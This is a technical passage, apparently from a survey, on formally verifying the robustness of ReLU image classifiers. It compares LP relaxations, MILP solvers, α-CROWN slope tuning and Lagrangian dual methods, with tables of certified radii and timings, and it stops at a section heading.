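Salman and colleagues trained ReLU image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in three ways. The prefix NOR stands for ordinary training, ADV for training on adversarial examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), and LPD for training on Wong and Kolter's dual bound. The first part of the experiment used two fully connected MNIST architectures, MLP-A with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and MLP-B with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

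Salman and colleagues estimate that running LP-ALL on ten images for a network with 10,000 neurons requires solving about 100,000 linear programs, which would take 11 days at ten seconds each. They spread the work over 1,000 CPU nodes and used more than 22 CPU-years in total.

For comparison with exact values, they ran a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which represents each unstable ReLU exactly by giving it an on/off variable. They stopped the solver after an hour, so on the harder networks it gives a range instead of a single value. The table gives bounds on the *robust error*, the share of test images for which some input within $\epsilon$ of the image is misclassified. The attack and the MILP give lower bounds, and the MILP, LP-ALL and LP-GREEDY give upper bounds.

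| Network | $\epsilon$ | LP-GREEDY | LP-ALL | MILP, upper | MILP, lower | PGD attack | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.03 | 13.40% | 10.04% | 5.78% | 4.18% | 4.17% | 1.53% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.05 | 33.09% | 23.29% | 11.38% | 6.11% | 6.06% | 1.62% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 34.37% | 16.25% | 15.86% | 3.33% |
| ADV-MLP-A | 0.1 | 67.50% | 60.14% | 30.81% | 14.36% | 11.51% | 4.18% |
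| NOR-MLP-B | 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 13.48% | 10.16% | 10.06% | 2.05% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 48.67% | 20.43% | 20.37% | 2.05% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.05 | 99.39% | 97.95% | 94.04% | 53.37% | 53.37% | 2.05% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 13.39% | 4.09% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.2 | 41.67% | 37.50% | 36.33% | 36.33% | 33.85% | 15.72% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.3 | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% | 59.85% | 57.29% | 39.22% |
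| LPD-MLP-B | 0.4 | 87.89% | 83.62% | 83.17% | 83.17% | 81.85% | 67.97% |

For ADV-MLP-B at $\epsilon=0.1$, LP-GREEDY leaves 71.34% of the images without a certificate. LP-ALL, which solves every LP, lowers this by about 10 percentage points, to 61.59%. The MILP lowers the upper bound on the error by another 27 points, to 34.37%, and the attack succeeds on 15.86%. In all seven rows for NOR and ADV networks, the gap between LP-ALL and the MILP's upper bound is larger than the gap between LP-GREEDY and LP-ALL. The true loss from the triangle relaxation may be even larger, because the MILP timed out on some images.

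ADV-MLP-A separates the losses most clearly because it has a single hidden layer, whose intermediate bounds are exact, so there is no interval loss. The 7.36-point gap between LP-GREEDY and LP-ALL is entirely slope loss, and the remaining gap to the true value, at least 29 points, is entirely triangle loss.

Training on the bound shrinks both gaps. With the same architecture and radius, LPD-MLP-B has an error of 18.32% under LP-GREEDY and 17.24% under LP-ALL, and its exact error is 14.45%. At larger radii, the gap between LP-GREEDY and LP-ALL becomes the larger of the two. At $\epsilon=0.3$, LP-GREEDY is 6.68 points above LP-ALL, which is within 0.32 points of the exact error. An LP solver would remove nearly all of the looseness on that network, though the network misclassifies 39.22% of images even without an attack.

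These percentages measure how many bounds are positive, not how large they are. On NOR-MLP-B at $\epsilon=0.05$, LP-GREEDY and LP-ALL differ by only 1.44 points because both fail on almost every image.

### The largest radius that each method can certify

In the second part, Salman and colleagues estimated the minimum adversarial distortion, the radius of the largest $\ell_\infty$ ball that contains no adversarial example. A binary search over $\epsilon$ with any of the three methods gives a lower bound on this radius, and a search with PGD gives an upper bound. They used only ten images from each dataset because LP-ALL requires so much computation. They trained the ADV and LPD networks at $\epsilon=0.1$ on MNIST and $8/255$ (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10.

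The architectures included convolutional networks and fully connected ones with up to nine hidden layers. The table shows the mean radii for four of them, in thousandths. The small convolutional network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, followed by fully connected layers.

| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 100 | NOR | 14.19 | 15.11 | 15.83 | 28.14 |
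| | ADV | 41.68 | 43.76 | 43.76 | 81.22 |
| | LPD | 81.50 | 85.33 | 85.33 | 118.10 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | NOR | 11.35 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 31.37 |
| | ADV | 19.41 | 21.12 | 25.41 | 94.57 |
| | LPD | 68.25 | 71.51 | 73.96 | 103.87 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | NOR | 14.98 | 16.29 | 18.87 | 52.70 |
| | ADV | 73.42 | 77.09 | 85.94 | 155.16 |
| | LPD | 153.17 | 160.83 | 160.83 | 226.72 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | NOR | 7.48 | 7.86 | 8.46 | 20.13 |
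| | ADV | 24.33 | 26.53 | 27.59 | 37.90 |
| | LPD | 67.34 | 72.27 | 77.84 | 157.01 |

The interval loss grows with depth. In the networks with two hidden layers, replacing Algorithm 1's intermediate bounds with LP optima raises the certified radius by at most 5%. With nine hidden layers, the gain is about 20% under NOR and ADV training, but only 3% under LPD training. The largest gain among the MNIST networks is 36%, from 6.42 to 8.76, for a deeper convolutional network with ordinary training.

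The slope loss is harder to determine from the reported results. Salman and colleagues stopped the searches for LP-LAST and LP-ALL at a tolerance of 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius. In 12 of the 27 rows for trained MNIST networks, LP-LAST's mean is 5% above LP-GREEDY's, to within rounding, so the measured gain is no larger than the tolerance. For one randomly initialised CIFAR-10 network, LP-LAST's mean is lower than LP-GREEDY's, 8.52 against 8.93, which could not happen with exact searches.

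For NOR and ADV networks on MNIST, even LP-ALL's radius is 1.5 to 5 times smaller than PGD's. For LPD networks the factor is below 1.5. The true radius lies between the two, so these factors are upper limits on the loss from the triangle relaxation. LPD training did not bring the same advantage on CIFAR-10, where the factor for the small convolutional network is 2.0 under LPD training and 1.4 under ADV training. This is possibly because the LPD network's radii are more than twice the radius used in training, and training did not push the bound to be tight at these larger radii.

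Salman and colleagues call the limit that LP-ALL reaches the *convex relaxation barrier*. The experiment did not run CROWN or DeepPoly, but the barrier applies to them too because their intermediate bounds are never tighter than LP-ALL's. CROWN may come closer to LP-ALL than LP-GREEDY does, since it certified larger radii than Fast-Lin, which uses LP-GREEDY's slopes.

Even LP-ALL's bounds get looser from layer to layer. Its intervals are optimal for the triangle LP but wider than the true ranges, so its triangles in later layers are larger than necessary.

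### Newer measurements

More recent papers measure parts of these gaps, but none of those below runs CROWN, the triangle LP and an exact solver on the same problems. Their results confirm that the triangle loss is large on ordinarily trained networks and small on networks trained to be verifiable. They also suggest that intermediate bounds matter more than the 2019 results on shallow networks indicated.

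*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) tests α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines CROWN-type bounds with branch and bound. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons at $\epsilon=0.026$, attacks show that at most 90% of the images are robust. α,β-CROWN verified 40% with a time limit of 2,000 seconds per image, and a full MILP also verified 40% with a limit of 10,000 seconds. Liao and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN briefly, followed by many small MILPs that computed bounds for each neuron while treating only a few ReLUs exactly. This left only 13% of the images undecided. The true share of robust images on this network is therefore between 77% and 90%, much higher than the 40% that α,β-CROWN verified even with branch and bound.

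The same paper measures how much the triangle relaxation loosens bounds at hidden neurons. For one image, the third layer's neurons had an average range of 1.76 with every ReLU relaxed. Treating 23 ReLUs exactly for each neuron reduced this to 1.09 but increased the time from 2.6 to 70 seconds. The LP's ranges were therefore at least 1.6 times the true ones on average. Liao and colleagues also found that the third layer's ranges were much wider when the second layer's bounds came from LPs rather than partial MILPs.

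Their one network trained with Wong's method behaves differently. It has 107,496 ReLUs, yet α,β-CROWN decided every image in about two seconds at $\epsilon=8/255$. It verified 25% of them, exactly the share that attacks could not break. But the network classifies only 29% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The barrier still motivates two papers from 2026. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, added constraints that link several neurons at once and solved 49% more queries than the basic version of their verifier, Marabou. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, used a relaxation that enforces quadratic relations between neurons and matched the exact MILP answer in 95% of cases on 100 ReLU networks. Neither result separates out the loss caused by the triangle relaxation, but both are consistent with a large loss.

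Giving each neuron its own interval is a particular weakness for $\ell_2$ balls. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* defines *geometric loss* as the looseness caused by enclosing a layer's pre-activations in a simpler set, and *functional loss* as the looseness caused by the linear bounds chosen on that set. It shows that a CROWN-type bound with the best slopes has no functional loss on a single layer's box. The geometric loss can be severe, because a box around an $n$-dimensional ball reaches $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball does, which is 28 times as far for $n = 784$.

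Some of the clearest figures on intermediate bounds come from *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024), which compared several methods on 85 MNIST problems from VNN-COMP, using networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. The methods included α-CROWN, which tunes CROWN's slopes by gradient descent, and the paper's own method, which solves a time-limited mixed-integer program for each bound.

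| Method | Average range of a ReLU's input | Average number of unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2028.35 | 633.53 |
| CROWN | 96.16 | 301.56 |
| α-CROWN | 53.52 | 269.35 |
| Mixed-integer programs | 12.38 | 101.78 |

Zhao and colleagues did not solve the triangle LPs, but LP-ALL's ranges can be no wider than α-CROWN's. CROWN's average range is therefore at least 42.6 wider than the LP's, and the LP's is at most 41.1 wider than the mixed-integer result. By this measure, CROWN's own slopes and intervals widen the range at least as much as the triangle relaxation was measured to, unlike in most of the 2019 results. Tuning the slopes appears to help less when judged by the number of unstable neurons. About two thirds of the neurons that CROWN leaves unstable are in fact stable, roughly 200 per problem, and tuning identifies only 32 of them.

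The benefit of LP-based intervals also varies with the problem. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) used LPs to tighten interval-arithmetic bounds on 1,080 trained networks, which raised the percentage of stable neurons by only 5.5 percent on average. The tighter bounds still gave a significant speedup when the networks were part of a larger optimisation problem.

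Verifiers often leave the interval loss in place because reducing it takes too much computation. Hidden neurons typically outnumber the outputs to be verified by several orders of magnitude, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out, and branch and bound would have to update the neurons' bounds in every subproblem. The paper concludes that updating all of them takes far more time than the tighter relaxation saves.

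## Reaching the triangle optimum without an LP solver

The slope loss arises because a verifier fixes the lower slopes before the final pass. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can instead try many slopes and keep the best bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searches for good slopes by gradient steps, a method now called α-CROWN. The Lagrangian dual and Lagrangian decomposition methods search over dual multipliers instead. All three methods replace the LP solver with passes through the network, which run well on a GPU.

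### Tuning the slopes by gradient steps

α-CROWN takes its first slopes from a cheap rule such as CROWN's, and then repeats three steps:

1. Run the backward pass with the current slopes and concretize.
2. Differentiate the resulting bound with respect to every slope.
3. Move each slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, and clip it to $[0,1]$.

The clipping keeps every bound along the way valid. Automatic differentiation software supplies the gradient, because the backward pass consists of ordinary matrix operations. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* describes DeepPoly as the special case with no gradient steps, and puts the price of $T$ steps at $T$ full backward passes. (Xu and colleagues' formula for the lower bound prints a minimum over the slopes where it needs a maximum. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*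 (2026) has it the right way round.)

With fixed intermediate bounds, the gradient has a simple form. Take the input $z_1^*$ that minimises the final linear function and run the relaxed network forwards from it, as in the proof that the backward pass solves its two-constraint LP. Let $\hat z_{i,j}^*$ be the pre-activation that neuron $j$ of layer $i$ gets in this run. The bound equals the output of the run, and the neuron's output $\alpha_{i,j}\hat z_{i,j}^*$ enters it with coefficient $a_{i,j}$. So for an unstable neuron on its lower line,

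$$\frac{\partial p_{\mathrm{back}}}{\partial\alpha_{i,j}}=a_{i,j}\,\hat z_{i,j}^* .$$

Since $a_{i,j}\ge 0$ where the lower line is used, a gradient step raises the slope where the relaxed pre-activation is positive and lowers it where that pre-activation is negative.

In the first section's one-input network, the bound was $0.05-|\alpha-\tfrac34|$. DeepPoly's slope of 0 gives a bound of $-0.7$. The minimising input is $t=1$, where the neuron's pre-activation is 1, so the gradient is 1. Steps of size 0.25 raise the slope to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the bound to $-0.45$, $-0.2$ and 0.05. The third bound is positive, which proves that the output is positive. A fourth step could overshoot, because the bound has a kink at its maximum and the gradient does not shrink to zero near it. The verifier therefore has to decrease the step size or keep the best bound found so far.

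### One set of slopes for each objective

By Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1, the maximum over all slopes in this search is exactly $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$ for fixed intermediate bounds that meet the condition in the section on the dual network. Xu and colleagues rely on the same fact when they say that the best slopes give the LP's solution for the same pre-activation bounds.

The theorem concerns a single specification, and different specifications can need different slopes. For the networks $f_w(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-wt$ from the comparison of slope rules, the bound is exact only at slope $w$, so no single slope makes the bounds for both $w=\tfrac14$ and $w=\tfrac34$ exact. For the same reason, the Luna propagator optimises the lower and upper bounds of an output with separate slopes. When Kern and colleagues have several properties to prove, they instead minimise the sum of the violations. The properties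 then share one set of slopes, so an individual bound may stay below its LP optimum.

### A search that gets stuck

In the original multipliers, the dual is a linear program, so any local maximum is global. With one hidden layer, this also holds for the slopes, because they enter $\hat\nu_1$ linearly and the term $-\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ is concave, which makes the bound concave in the slopes. With two or more hidden layers, the slopes of different layers multiply each other, and a local maximum may not be global. *Fastened CROWN* proves that optimising the bounding lines is in general a non-convex problem for networks with more than two layers, counting the output layer.

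A small example shows what can go wrong. Let $t$ range over $[-1,1]$ and take

$$f(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\tfrac12\bigr)-\tfrac12t ,$$

where always-active neurons carry $t$ to the output. The true minimum is $-\tfrac14$, at $t=\tfrac12$. The two unstable neurons have the exact ranges $[-1,1]$ and $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$, which we keep fixed. With slope $\alpha_2$ at the inner neuron and $\alpha_3$ at the outer one, the backward pass gives

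$$f(t)\;\ge\;\alpha_3\bigl(\alpha_2t-\tfrac12\bigr)-\tfrac12t\;\ge\;-\bigl|\alpha_2\alpha_3-\tfrac12\bigr|-\tfrac12\alpha_3 .$$

Both ranges are symmetric, so with DeepPoly's tie rule the search starts at $\alpha_2=\alpha_3=0$, where the bound is $-\tfrac12$. Near this point, the bound equals $-\tfrac12+\alpha_3(\alpha_2-\tfrac12)$. Raising $\alpha_3$ lowers the bound while $\alpha_2<\tfrac12$, and changing $\alpha_2$ has no effect while $\alpha_3=0$. The search therefore stops immediately, although $\alpha_2=1$ and $\alpha_3=\tfrac12$ would give $-\tfrac14$, the exact minimum. With CROWN's tie rule, the search starts at slope 1 for both neurons, where the bound is worse, at $-1$, but small enough gradient steps from there lead to $-\tfrac14$.

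The multipliers explain the trap. The inequality $z\ge\hat z$ has multiplier $\tau_3=\alpha_3$ at the outer neuron and $\tau_2=\alpha_2\alpha_3$ at the inner one. In these variables the bound is

$$-\bigl|\tau_2-\tfrac12\bigr|-\tfrac12\tau_3,\qquad 0\le\tau_2\le\tau_3\le 1,$$

which is concave. Raising both multipliers together from 0 to $\tfrac12$ improves the bound steadily from $-\tfrac12$ to $-\tfrac14$. But $\alpha_2$ is the ratio $\tau_2/\tau_3$, which is 1 along this whole path. A tiny move in the multipliers is thus a jump from 0 to 1 in the inner slope, and gradient steps on the slopes never see it.

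Xu and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may not find the global optimum. This affects a verifier only mildly, because a search that keeps its best bound never returns a looser bound than the rule it started from. Starting from slopes strictly between 0 and 1, or trying more than one start, may avoid the problem in the example and takes little extra computation. The comparison with Gurobi below gives some idea of how much this loosens the bounds on real networks.

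### Whether α-CROWN can beat a linear program

α-CROWN's bounds can be tighter than the LP's, as Xu and colleagues claim, because α-CROWN can also improve the intermediate bounds. An LP solver receives triangles with $l$ and $u$ fixed and optimises only the output bound. With the same fixed triangles, the best slopes would only reach the LP optimum. But α-CROWN computes the intermediate bounds by backward passes too, so they also depend on slopes. The gradient flows through them, and a step can improve the final bound by narrowing an interval in the middle of the network.

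The example that separated the three losses in the previous section shows the effect. The task was to find an upper bound on $8x_9-7x_7-x_1$ in DeepPoly's two-input network, where the true maximum is 1. With parallel slopes, $x_7$ has the range $[-1,3]$ and the bound is 8. Solving the LP with this range gives 7. The lower bound on $x_7$ is $-2\max(\alpha_5,\alpha_6)$, where $\alpha_5$ and $\alpha_6$ are the slopes of the two first-layer neurons in the pass that computes it. Lowering both slopes to 0 narrows the range to $[0,3]$, so $x_9=x_7$ and the bound falls to 2, well below the LP's 7.

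They beat it only because its interval was loose. LP-ALL, which solves a linear program for every intermediate bound, also returns 2, and no setting of the slopes can do better than LP-ALL on any network. The proof goes through the layers:

- In the first hidden layer, both methods have the same exact intervals.
- Suppose that up to layer $i$ each of α-CROWN's intervals contains the corresponding interval of LP-ALL. A triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU graph over its interval, so the triangle on the wider interval contains the other. Every point that satisfies LP-ALL's constraints then also satisfies the constraints built on α-CROWN's intervals. (Here it matters that LP-ALL's intervals are optima over the earlier layers, so its feasible points always lie inside them.)
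- α-CROWN's bound on a neuron of layer $i+1$ is the value of a dual feasible solution for the looser program. It cannot exceed that program's optimum, which in turn cannot exceed LP-ALL's. So the containment carries over to layer $i+1$, and in the end to the output.

The argument holds for a separate set of slopes for every neuron and any number of gradient steps. It assumes that the LPs are solved exactly and that α-CROWN uses no intervals computed by a method tighter than the triangle relaxation.

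A plot by Xu and colleagues, which follows one bound over 200 iterations, is consistent with this. At the start, the LP built on CROWN's intervals gives a much tighter bound than the backward pass, but α-CROWN's tuned bound soon becomes tighter than that LP's. A new LP built on the tuned intervals is slightly tighter than α-CROWN, as it must be if the slopes have not quite reached their optimum for those intervals.

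They overstate their case when they write that an LP solver cannot achieve the same improvement because making $l$ and $u$ variables would make the problem non-linear. That is true of a single linear program, but LP-ALL avoids the problem by solving many in sequence. Wang and colleagues similarly say that LP verifiers have to use fixed intermediate bounds, though their claim to outperform "typical LP verifiers" is accurate, because the typical verifier of the time took its intervals from an untuned backward pass or from interval arithmetic. Solving an LP for each interval is an established optimisation technique called optimisation-based bound tightening, and Zhao and colleagues identify it with Salman and colleagues' convex relaxation barrier. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) more cautiously call α-CROWN's bounds "competitive with LP relaxations".

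### Tuned slopes against Gurobi

Lyu and colleagues tuned slopes by projected gradient steps a year before α-CROWN. Their method, FROWN, deliberately breaks self-consistency by allowing different lines in the earlier layers for each neuron it bounds. For a ReLU, it keeps the upper side of the triangle and searches over the slope of the lower line. They compared FROWN with LP-ALL, using the commercial solver Gurobi to compute all bounds, including the intermediate ones, layer by layer from linear programs that contain both lower sides of each triangle. The comparison therefore measures how much of the possible gain the gradient steps capture.

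The table gives their average certified $\ell_\infty$ radii for ReLU networks and the time per image. Both methods ran on a single CPU. The first three networks diagnose faults in electric motors, and "20 × 20" means 20 layers of 20 neurons.

| Network | CROWN | Tuned slopes | LP | Time, tuned (s) | Time, LP (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, 4 × 20 | 0.2019 | 0.2247 | 0.2269 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
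| Motor, 8 × 20 | 0.2094 | 0.2365 | 0.2526 | 1.81 | 4.19 |
| Motor, 12 × 20 | 0.1996 | 0.2496 | 0.2740 | 4.39 | 9.46 |
| MNIST, 5 × 20 | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 0.0287 | 1.26 | 11.93 |
| MNIST, 20 × 20 | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43.31 | 199.40 |
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10.42 | 446.07 |
| MNIST, 7 × 100 | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | none | 44.94 | over 10,000 |

On the 20-layer MNIST network, tuning by gradient steps raises CROWN's radius by 31% and the LP raises it by 34%, so tuning achieves about nine tenths of the LP's gain in less than a quarter of the time. The share is similar for two other networks and about two thirds for the remaining three. It shows no clear trend with depth, although deeper networks have more slopes to multiply together. Tuning's speed advantage depends mostly on width. With 20 neurons per layer, the LP takes 2 to 10 times as long as tuning. With 100 neurons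 per layer, it takes 43 times as long on the five-layer network and did not finish one image in 10,000 seconds on the seven-layer network.

The tuned radius is below the LP's in every row with both values, as the argument about LP-ALL requires. One ReLU result elsewhere in the same experiment contradicts this argument. For $\ell_2$ balls on the 5 × 20 MNIST network, tuning certified a radius of 0.5710 and the LP 0.5587. On one sigmoid network, the LP's average was also below CROWN's, 0.2494 against 0.3233. Lyu and colleagues suggest that Gurobi may not have converged to the optimum and that the random choice of samples causes fluctuations. At least one of these explanations must be right for the ReLU result, because exact solutions on the same images could not reverse the order.

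Lyu and colleagues could not use the LP on their CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer. On these networks they tuned the slopes for groups of neurons at a time to reduce computation, and the $\ell_\infty$ radii of the ReLU networks grew by 1% to 9%.

### The Lagrangian dual

Dvijotham and colleagues' dual, which the section on the dual network mentioned, keeps the multipliers as free variables and so stays concave. It begins with the original network, not with a relaxation. Attach a multiplier $\nu_{i+1}$ to each equation $\hat z_{i+1}=W_iz_i+b_i$, as before, and a multiplier $\hat\nu_i$ to each equation $z_i=\max(0,\hat z_i)$. Unlike in the dual network, $\hat\nu_i$ need not equal $W_i^\top\nu_{i+1}$, so write $g_i=W_i^\top\nu_{i+1}$ for the latter. Then let every variable range over its known interval and minimise the Lagrangian. With $\nu_k=-c$, the problem falls apart into one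 small minimisation per variable:

$$\begin{aligned}
d(\nu,\hat\nu)={}&-x^\top g_1-\epsilon\|g_1\|_1-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}b_i^\top\nu_{i+1}\\
&+\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\sum_j\Bigl[\min_{z}\,(\hat\nu_{i,j}-g_{i,j})\,z\;+\;\min_{l_{i,j}\le\hat z\le u_{i,j}}\bigl(\nu_{i,j}\hat z-\hat\nu_{i,j}\max(0,\hat z)\bigr)\Bigr],
\end{aligned}$$

where $z$ ranges from $\max(0,l_{i,j})$ to $\max(0,u_{i,j})$. The first inner minimum lies at one end of the interval. In the second, the function is linear on either side of 0, so it is enough to check $l$, 0 and $u$. Every term is a minimum of linear functions of the multipliers, which makes $d$ concave, and any values of the multipliers give a valid bound.

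This dual is formulated without the triangle, but its optimum is no closer to the true minimum than $p_{\mathrm{LP}}$. Salman and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that its optimum equals that of the dual of the best layer-wise relaxation, which for ReLU is the triangle. By their strong-duality theorem, this value is also the optimum of the triangle LP with interval constraints.

This is because the second inner minimum minimises a linear function, $\nu\hat z-\hat\nu y$, over the points $(\hat z,y)$ on the bent line of the ReLU. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so replacing the bent line by the triangle does not change the minimum. The original problem contains the exact equation $z=\max(0,\hat z)$, but the minimum of the Lagrangian depends only on the convex hull of that equation's graph. The same holds for sigmoid, tanh, step functions and max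 pooling over disjoint windows, each with its own convex hull in place of the triangle.

### Lagrangian decomposition

Bunel and colleagues' decomposition, which De Palma and colleagues develop further, gives every hidden pre-activation two copies. One is the value that leaves a linear layer, the other is the value that enters the next ReLU. The first copy belongs to a subproblem with the preceding layers' variables, and the second to a subproblem that consists of one layer of triangles and the linear layer after it. The only link between the subproblems is the requirement that the two copies agree, and the dual puts a multiplier on that requirement alone. In the notation here this multiplier is $\nu_i$, and an unstable neuron contributes

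$$\min_{(\hat z,z)\,\in\,\text{triangle}}\bigl(\nu_{i,j}\hat z-g_{i,j}z\bigr)=\min\bigl\{\,l_{i,j}\nu_{i,j},\;\;0,\;\;u_{i,j}(\nu_{i,j}-g_{i,j})\,\bigr\},$$

the smallest of the values at the three corners. The terms for the input ball and the biases are the same as in $d$. Call the result $q(\nu)$.

The decomposition thus has one multiplier for each hidden neuron, where Dvijotham and colleagues' dual has two. Its bound is also never looser for the same $\nu$, since De Palma and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that $q(\nu)\ge d(\nu,\hat\nu)$ for every $\hat\nu$, with equality if $\hat\nu_i=W_i^\top\nu_{i+1}$. At a point on the ReLU graph, the expression $\nu\hat z-gz$ is the sum of the two expressions that $d$ minimises separately. Minimising them separately allows a neuron's output to take different values in the two expressions, and the sum of two minima is at most the minimum of the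 sum. Both duals reach the value of the triangle LP at their optimum, so the decomposition's advantage is a better bound when the search stops early.

The simplest solver for $q$ is a supergradient method, which extends gradient ascent to concave functions with kinks. Each iteration solves the subproblems at the current $\nu$, then moves $\nu$ in proportion to the difference between the two copies of each pre-activation. De Palma and colleagues' second solver, the proximal method, adds a quadratic penalty on this difference to the subproblems. Its iterations take longer, but its step sizes can be computed in closed form.

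In the example with the stuck slopes, the concave duals have no suboptimal local maximum. The backward pass with both slopes at 0 corresponds to $\nu_2=\nu_3=0$ at the two unstable neurons, where $q=-\tfrac12$. Moving both multipliers together from 0 to $-\tfrac12$ raises $q$ steadily to $-\tfrac14$. This is the path on which $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ rise together.

### Starting from a CROWN bound

If a search over multipliers starts with all of them set to zero, its initial bound is only the one from interval arithmetic. De Palma and colleagues' Proposition 3 gives a better starting point, because it shows that any bound from a backward pass on a ReLU network is also the value of both duals at a point that one backward pass computes.

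The point comes from the dual network, where $\hat\nu_i=W_i^\top\nu_{i+1}$ and the layer rule gives $\nu_i$ from $\hat\nu_i$. Then $\hat\nu_i=g_i$, so the first inner minimum in $d$ is zero and $d=q$. An unstable neuron contributes the minimum of $\nu\hat z-\hat\nu z$ over its triangle, which is $l[\nu]_+$, as shown in the section on the dual network. Stable neurons contribute nothing, because $\nu=\hat\nu$ for active ones and $\nu=0$ for inactive ones. The sum over all neurons is therefore the last term of Wong and Kolter's $J$. The other terms already agree, so $q=d=J=p_{\mathrm{back}}$.

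A solver that starts at this point and keeps the best value it finds gives a bound at least as tight as CROWN's. With enough steps, the bound approaches the triangle optimum for the given intervals, whereas α-CROWN's search over slopes cannot guarantee this.

### Speed and tightness compared

De Palma and colleagues timed the dual methods on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs. All methods used the same intermediate bounds, the better of CROWN's and Wong and Kolter's in each layer, and all the dual solvers started from CROWN. For equal running time, the supergradient method on $q$ gave consistently better bounds than the same method on Dvijotham and colleagues' dual, and the proximal method's bounds were better still on average. The dual solvers took about a thousand times as long as CROWN's single pass, and Gurobi, on four CPU cores, was far slower still. Stopping Gurobi early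 made its bounds much worse but saved little time, because even one iteration of its simplex algorithm takes a long time.

Whether a tighter bound is worth the extra time depends on its use. In branch and bound, a loose bound leads to more splitting. The next table shows average results from De Palma and colleagues, who ran the same search with different bounding methods on two CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit per property.

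| Bounding method | Base: time (s) | Subproblems | Timeouts | Deep: time (s) | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward passes only | 2,418 | 725,628 | 66% | 2,055 | 382,353 | 53% |
| Gurobi | 1,352 | 7,014 | 25% | 783 | 848 | 7% |
| Lagrangian dual | 813 | 135,686 | 20% | 257 | 21,929 | 4% |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 776 | 147,347 | 19% | 229 | 14,851 | 3% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 809 | 166,478 | 20% | 207 | 18,140 | 3% |

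Backward passes with preset slopes processed by far the most subproblems and still performed worst. Gurobi needed the fewest, but took so long on each that it also performed worse than the dual methods. The hardware favoured the dual methods, which ran on a GPU while Gurobi ran on six CPU cores. However, being able to use a GPU well is part of their advantage, since LP solvers make little use of GPUs.

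α-CROWN does not appear in this table, but Xu and colleagues compared it with an earlier version of the decomposition on closely related problems. They used the same rule for choosing which neuron to split, so the differences come mainly from the bounds. The table gives average times in seconds, again with a limit of one hour.

| Problems | LP solver | Decomposition | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522.5 | 15.7 | 11.9 |
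| Base, medium | 1,335.4 | 51.9 | 42.0 |
| Base, hard | 2,875.2 | 628.0 | 633.9 |
| Wide | 3,325.7 | 510.6 | 375.2 |
| Deep | 2,855.2 | 230.1 | 81.6 |

On the deep network, the LP-based verifier timed out on 54% of the properties, the decomposition on 4.4% and α-CROWN on 1.6%. Tuning the slopes improved on the decomposition in every group of problems except the hard ones on the Base network.

Part of the speedup over the LP solver comes from processing hundreds of subproblems at once. Xu and colleagues measured the effects of batching and slope tuning separately. With batches but untuned slopes, their verifier was 4% to 11% slower than the LP-based one, so batching alone did not make up for the loose bounds. With tuned slopes but no batches, it was 2 to 10 times as fast as the LP-based one, and with both, 5 to 44 times. This took only a modest amount of tuning, with 100 gradient steps for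 the first bound and 10 for each later subproblem. By their account, the decomposition takes hundreds of iterations for a single subproblem.

The methods also differ in how they handle the interval loss. A dual solver, like an LP solver, takes the triangles as given. It could also compute the intermediate bounds, but Bunel and colleagues note that a looser method may be used for them to save computation. α-CROWN narrows the intervals as a by-product of tuning the output bound, but gives up the guarantee of reaching the optimum for fixed intervals.

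## What happens when constraints beyond the triangle are added

Tuned slopes and dual solvers can at best reach the optimum of the triangle LP. To get a tighter bound from the same intervals, a verifier needs constraints that the triangles don't imply. For example, the first two ReLU outputs in DeepPoly's two-input network satisfy $x_5+x_6\le 2$, because their pre-activations $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ are each at most 2, and so is their sum, $2x_1$. Each triangle describes one ReLU on its own interval, so the two together allow $x_5=2$ and $x_6=1$. The LP reaches its upper bound of 5.5 on $x_{11}$ at this point, although the true maximum is 5.

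Each new linear constraint adds one multiplier to the dual, and weak duality holds as before. A backward pass can still compute the dual value if it multiplies each new constraint's coefficients by that constraint's multiplier and adds the results to the coefficients it propagates.

### Split constraints: β-CROWN

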